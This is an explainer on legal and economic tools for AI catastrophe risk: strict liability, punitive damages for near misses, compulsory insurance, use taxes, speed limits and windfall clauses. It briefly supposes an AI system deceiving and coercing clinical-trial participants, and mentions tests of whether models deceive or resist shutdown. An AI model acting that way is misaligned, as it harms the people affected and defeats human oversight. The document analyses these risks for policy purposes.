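The United States mostly relies on existing tort law (the law of compensation for harm), consumer protection and industry-specific enforcement, according to *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). Courts are only beginning to apply this law to AI. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes lawsuits that seven families filed in November 2025, alleging that developers' chatbots induced psychosis and encouraged suicide. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but does not require them to insure against those risks. The White House Accord does not require insurance either.

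The European Union has gone further on liability by revising its Product Liability Directive to treat software and AI systems as products, so injured people do not have to prove that the producer was careless. As adopted in 2024, the directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants still have to show that the product was defective, and a bankrupt producer cannot pay them.

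Strict liability for catastrophes is still a proposal in the United States. A model bill for American states, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would impose it on frontier developers, so victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect. The institute also complains that developers use contracts to pass liability on to business customers, who have little ability to test or safeguard the models.

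### Damages for near misses

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging developers for catastrophic risk while they can still pay. If an AI system causes a limited accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for that risk.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them each suffer $100,000 of harm. Ordinary compensation would total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 people receives another $20 million.

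*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, also by Weil, gives a formula for dividing the money:

plaintiff's punitive damages = expected uninsurable harm × plaintiff's share of all ordinary compensation × relative elasticity.

The elasticity measures how closely an injury is linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If those precautions cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. The relative elasticity is a case's elasticity divided by the average, so the developer pays more for accidents that are more closely linked to the catastrophe.

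Like Tan's liability for the leader, the damages fall only on the developer responsible, so they do not cancel out when a lab compares racing with coming second. In the earlier example, a shortcut brought a lab an expected gain of 10 and an expected loss to itself of 1. If the shortcut also added 10 percentage points to the chance of a near miss, and the lab had to pay 100 when one occurred, its expected cost would rise from 1 to 11 and it would refuse the shortcut. If the shortcut added only 5 percentage points, the expected cost would be 6 and the lab would go ahead.

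The proposal therefore depends on near misses being fairly common. In the clinical trial, damages of $2 billion cover the full expected harm only if such a case was certain to arise. If the chance was one in ten, the company expected to pay only $200 million, and the court would have to award $20 billion to make the company account for the whole risk. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil accepts that his method does not work for dangers that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

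Developers might also learn to prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this in an exchange under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and says it is why the formula should weight elasticity heavily. But someone would have to estimate it, perhaps from tests of whether a model deceives people or resists being shut down. Weil replies that any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how a particular system failed.

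American courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to award a large multiple of ordinary compensation, such as the multiple of 200 in the clinical trial. Weil thinks state courts could change these rules, but he would prefer legislation, because developers need to know about the liability before they decide what to build.

Damages for a near miss can exceed what a company owns, even though nobody has died. If killing every American counts as a loss of $3,400 trillion, the damages for a one-in-a-million chance of doing so are $3.4 billion, which a large company could pay. A company worth $1 trillion could pay for a chance of at most about 0.03 percent. A lab that runs a 1 percent risk is therefore judgment-proof again, meaning it can't pay the damages it would owe.

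Economic theory partly supports the idea. In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, Chen and Hua (2024) modelled products such as self-driving vehicles and found that charging firms more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can improve welfare, because firms then give their AI less autonomy. But in their model, liability could not produce the right amount of research aimed specifically at extreme risks. In a later version, they add that regulations limiting those risks can perform better. Ramakrishnan (2026), in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also calls for regulation before the harm occurs, with government institutions or neutral experts checking that developers investigate and reduce the risks.

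### Making developers buy insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. A developer could not deploy a model unless it persuaded an insurer to cover it or raised enough money to cover itself. Developers would then face the cost of the risk at deployment instead of after any harm, and an insurer, which is more cautious, would have a say in the decision.

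Insurance can also make people less careful because somebody else pays for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them pay part of each loss, inspect their work, require particular precautions or refuse to cover them. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to meet requirements only on paper and hide information.

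Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the developer's customers. These people have no influence over the developer before a disaster, unlike customers, who already punish a company whose product often fails. Existing policies offer little protection against such accidents because they almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and they limit how much the insurer pays for a single error.

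The total cover available is also small. Trout puts the most that one company can buy at about $20 billion, and the spare capital of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion. If a lab has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a fair annual premium for $20 billion of cover would be only $20 million. The premium would reflect only 2 percent of the expected harm, so most of any gain in safety would have to come from the insurer's conditions and its power to refuse cover.

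Trout similarly concludes that requiring the largest companies to carry $20 billion of insurance would not make them much less judgment-proof, because Alphabet or Microsoft could pay that amount without it. The requirement would make more difference for smaller developers, though a developer's size can change quickly. Trout put Anthropic's annual revenue at about $2 billion in 2025, less than a fifth of what the company expected from a single quarter of 2026.

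Insurers could, however, correct other problems in a race, such as each lab's reluctance to pay for safety research that also helps its competitors. An insurer covering several labs would save money on all of them by funding this research, and could lower their safety costs by sharing the results. It would also lose money whichever lab had an accident, so it would care about dangers that labs ignore when they consider only their own share of the harm.

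Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that developers buy catastrophic cover from one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. A developer could not meet the requirement through an insurer it owned alone, because it would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, though it did not fund the research.

Trout and Weil disagree about liability for damage above the insurance limit. Trout favours strict but limited liability for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents. American nuclear law has combined limited liability with compulsory insurance since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Weil thinks this is a poor model for AI because engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. A limit makes the risk easier to insure but leaves developers with no financial reason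 to worry about the worst outcomes.

AI Frontiers recommends catastrophe bonds, which could raise the limit on private cover by bringing in outside investors, who would lose their money if a disaster happened. For disasters beyond any private cover, Trout suggests that governments charge risk-based premiums and spend the money on safety. Such a premium is really a tax, since there would be no payout after an extinction.

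Wider liability could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect. In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, Geistfeld (2026) warns that strict liability could greatly increase what people pay to insure against injury. They would be worse off if the extra cost exceeded the benefit from fewer accidents.

### Taxes and limits on use

A government can collect a tax before anything goes wrong, so a tax can work even on a company that could never pay for the disaster. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024), each sector of the economy chooses when to switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. If a disaster happens, some sectors cannot switch back. Firms count only part of the damage, so they switch too early.

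The tax that corrects this for one sector is

τ = *μλη*(*δ* − *γ*)*Q*/(*ρ* − *g*).

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming, *λ* is the rate at which it arrives if it is, and *η* is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. *Q* is the quality of the new technology, which in the main example equals what the sector produces with it. The damage to society is *δQ*, and the firm counts *γQ*. *ρ* is the discount rate, and *g* is the new technology's growth rate.

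In their illustration, *μ* is 20 percent, *λ* is 5 percent a year, *η* is one half and *ρ* is 4 percent. If society would lose four times the sector's output and the firm counts a loss of twice its output, the tax starts at 71 percent of output when the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, and at 500 percent, which amounts to a ban, when it grows by 3.8 percent. Faster growth makes the eventual damage larger, while the loss from a short delay is small compared with the long-run benefits.

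The best policy is to wait and see, because each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one will happen. In the same illustration, full adoption takes about 40 years at the lower growth rate and almost 60 at the higher one. But if the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The formula needs a separate estimate for every sector. A single tax rate cannot change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, and the firms with the least to lose may be the ones that would harm society most. Acemoglu and Lensman show that, in that case, temporarily banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors can be better than no regulation.

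This tax prices the risk of using AI, whereas the race models are mostly about developing it. The model includes no rivals and no first-mover prize. It also assumes that the disaster arrives at the same rate however widely firms use the technology, so delay limits the damage but does not make a disaster less likely. The case for a tax could be stronger in a race where haste causes the disaster, but this formula would not give the right amount.

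Taxes collected after the harm occurs can also fail because developers and regulators disagree about the danger. Suppose an AI system is worth 10 to each user, and the regulator expects each use to cause 15 of harm to other people, but the developer expects only 5. If the developer has to pay for the harm afterwards, it expects to pay 5 and releases the system. Charging 15 in advance would prevent the release.

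Guerreiro and colleagues show that advance taxes still fail if the developer can first test the system on a small group. An optimistic developer expects good results, so it values the test more and includes too many people. A tax could correct this only if the regulator knew how optimistic the developer was, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. The economists therefore recommend limiting the number of people in the test, then approving or withdrawing the system based on the results. This also works when a developer could not pay the full damages.

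In a January 2024 version of the study, Guerreiro and colleagues instead found that neither testing nor approval was enough, and favoured compulsory testing combined with liability. The 2026 result measures welfare using the regulator's beliefs, so a regulator that is too fearful would block useful systems. It also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, but a small trial would offer much less protection if a system could cause a catastrophe from inside the lab.

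*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a limit on how fast a developer can scale up a technology. The regulator raises the limit over time, based on what it learns from the technology's use and from waiting. The developer pays nothing below the limit, which matters because it may know more than the regulator, and a tax could distort its response to bad news. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), combines a hard upper limit with a fixed tax, which likewise adds no charge for further research.

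They prove that the speed limit gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the developer might learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's. It is also the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would still want to follow later. The guarantee is modest because, at worst, society does only as well as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself using just its own information.

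Koh and Sanguanmoo's model has a single developer. With several, competition might push every lab up to its limit, and any private warnings the labs had would go unused. A limit covering all of them would still stop them from going faster, much like the common rule in Gan's model. It would reduce how much competition could affect speed, though it would not put a price on the risk or reduce the prize.

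### Giving away the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies would share the prize by promising to donate a large part of any extraordinary profits to good causes. Bova and colleagues added this promise to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which enmity *e* measures how bad a rival's safe victory is compared with a disaster.

The winner gives away a share *τ* of the prize. Firms may like the donations less than keeping the money, and *d* measures how much less, on the same scale as enmity. If *d* is 0, a donation is as good as winning, and if *d* is 1, it is as bad as a disaster. The firms then behave as if their enmity were

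*e*(1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*).

The following results come from their formulas with two firms, an enmity of 0.5, a maximum capability *μ* of 2 and public information about capabilities. A payoff of 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping the whole prize.

| Share pledged | Risk if *d* is 0.2 | Expected payoff if *d* is 0.2 | Risk if *d* is 0.6 | Expected payoff if *d* is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
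| None | 23% | 0.58 | 23% | 0.58 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.67 | 17% | 0.48 |
| 90% | 3% | 0.77 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0% | 0.40 |

If the firms like the causes, they gain by promising to give everything away, because they value the extra safety more than the lost profit. In this race, they would accept a full pledge if *d* is at most about 0.42. Bova and colleagues found that firms in more dangerous races are willing to accept causes they like less.

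A firm might change its mind after learning that it is ahead. Suppose the leader has a lead of 0.2 and *d* is 0.2. Without a clause, its safety level and payoff are both 0.4. If both firms pledge 65 percent of the prize, the leader can choose total safety and its payoff rises to 0.87. The trailing firm's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.70.

Bova and colleagues conclude from results like these that firms would rarely want to withdraw. However, a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can already be totally safe and still win, so the clause would take some of its winnings without making the race safer. With these settings, the lead is that large in 56 percent of races. A leader that far ahead would leave if it knew it could, and firms would have to sign before they knew who was ahead.

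The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, which stops firms from benefiting without joining but also lets a single firm block it. The same payoff formulas suggest that a known leader could sometimes act alone. With a lead of 0.2 and *d* at 0.2, a leader that alone pledged the whole prize could also choose total safety, and its payoff would double from 0.4 to 0.8. Its rival would mind losing less because the money would go to causes the rival liked.

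A clause promising to share the prize works only if the rival believes it. Bova and colleagues note that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The prize must also be something the winner can give away. Donating profits would do little to reassure a country that feared military defeat. The clause also does not make firms count harm to outsiders, so it improves safety only to the extent that firms fear a disaster themselves. In Tan's model, where a shared disaster cancels out, the follower must receive almost half the prize before the leader waits as long as a social planner would.

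### When a developer or country stays outside

In the earlier example, two labs could each take a shortcut, and each would lose 100 in a disaster. A charge of 20 on the shortcut makes both hold back. If only one lab has to pay, the other takes the shortcut, and its chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent. The charge still halves the added risk if each shortcut creates a separate danger. But if the first shortcut creates all the danger, the charge gives the exempt lab an advantage without reducing the risk.

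Strong liability in one country could also lead developers to move elsewhere. Weil notes that a foreign developer would still be liable for harming people in that country, but that courts would struggle to collect damages if the developer had few assets there. He suggests a treaty in which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforce each other's judgments, though he doubts that it is feasible. Tran (2026) finds in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that rules and institutions for compensating harm across borders remain underdeveloped.

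Governments are even harder to deter with liability. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil expects officials to respond more to politics than to the prospect of paying damages. Liability would therefore be much less effective if a government took over the leading labs.

Insurance requirements and taxes on use can apply to some foreign companies, because a country can impose them as a condition of selling there. A developer that wanted American or European customers would then have to pay, no matter where it trained its models. A state building AI for its own armed forces would not need those customers, so the condition would not affect it.
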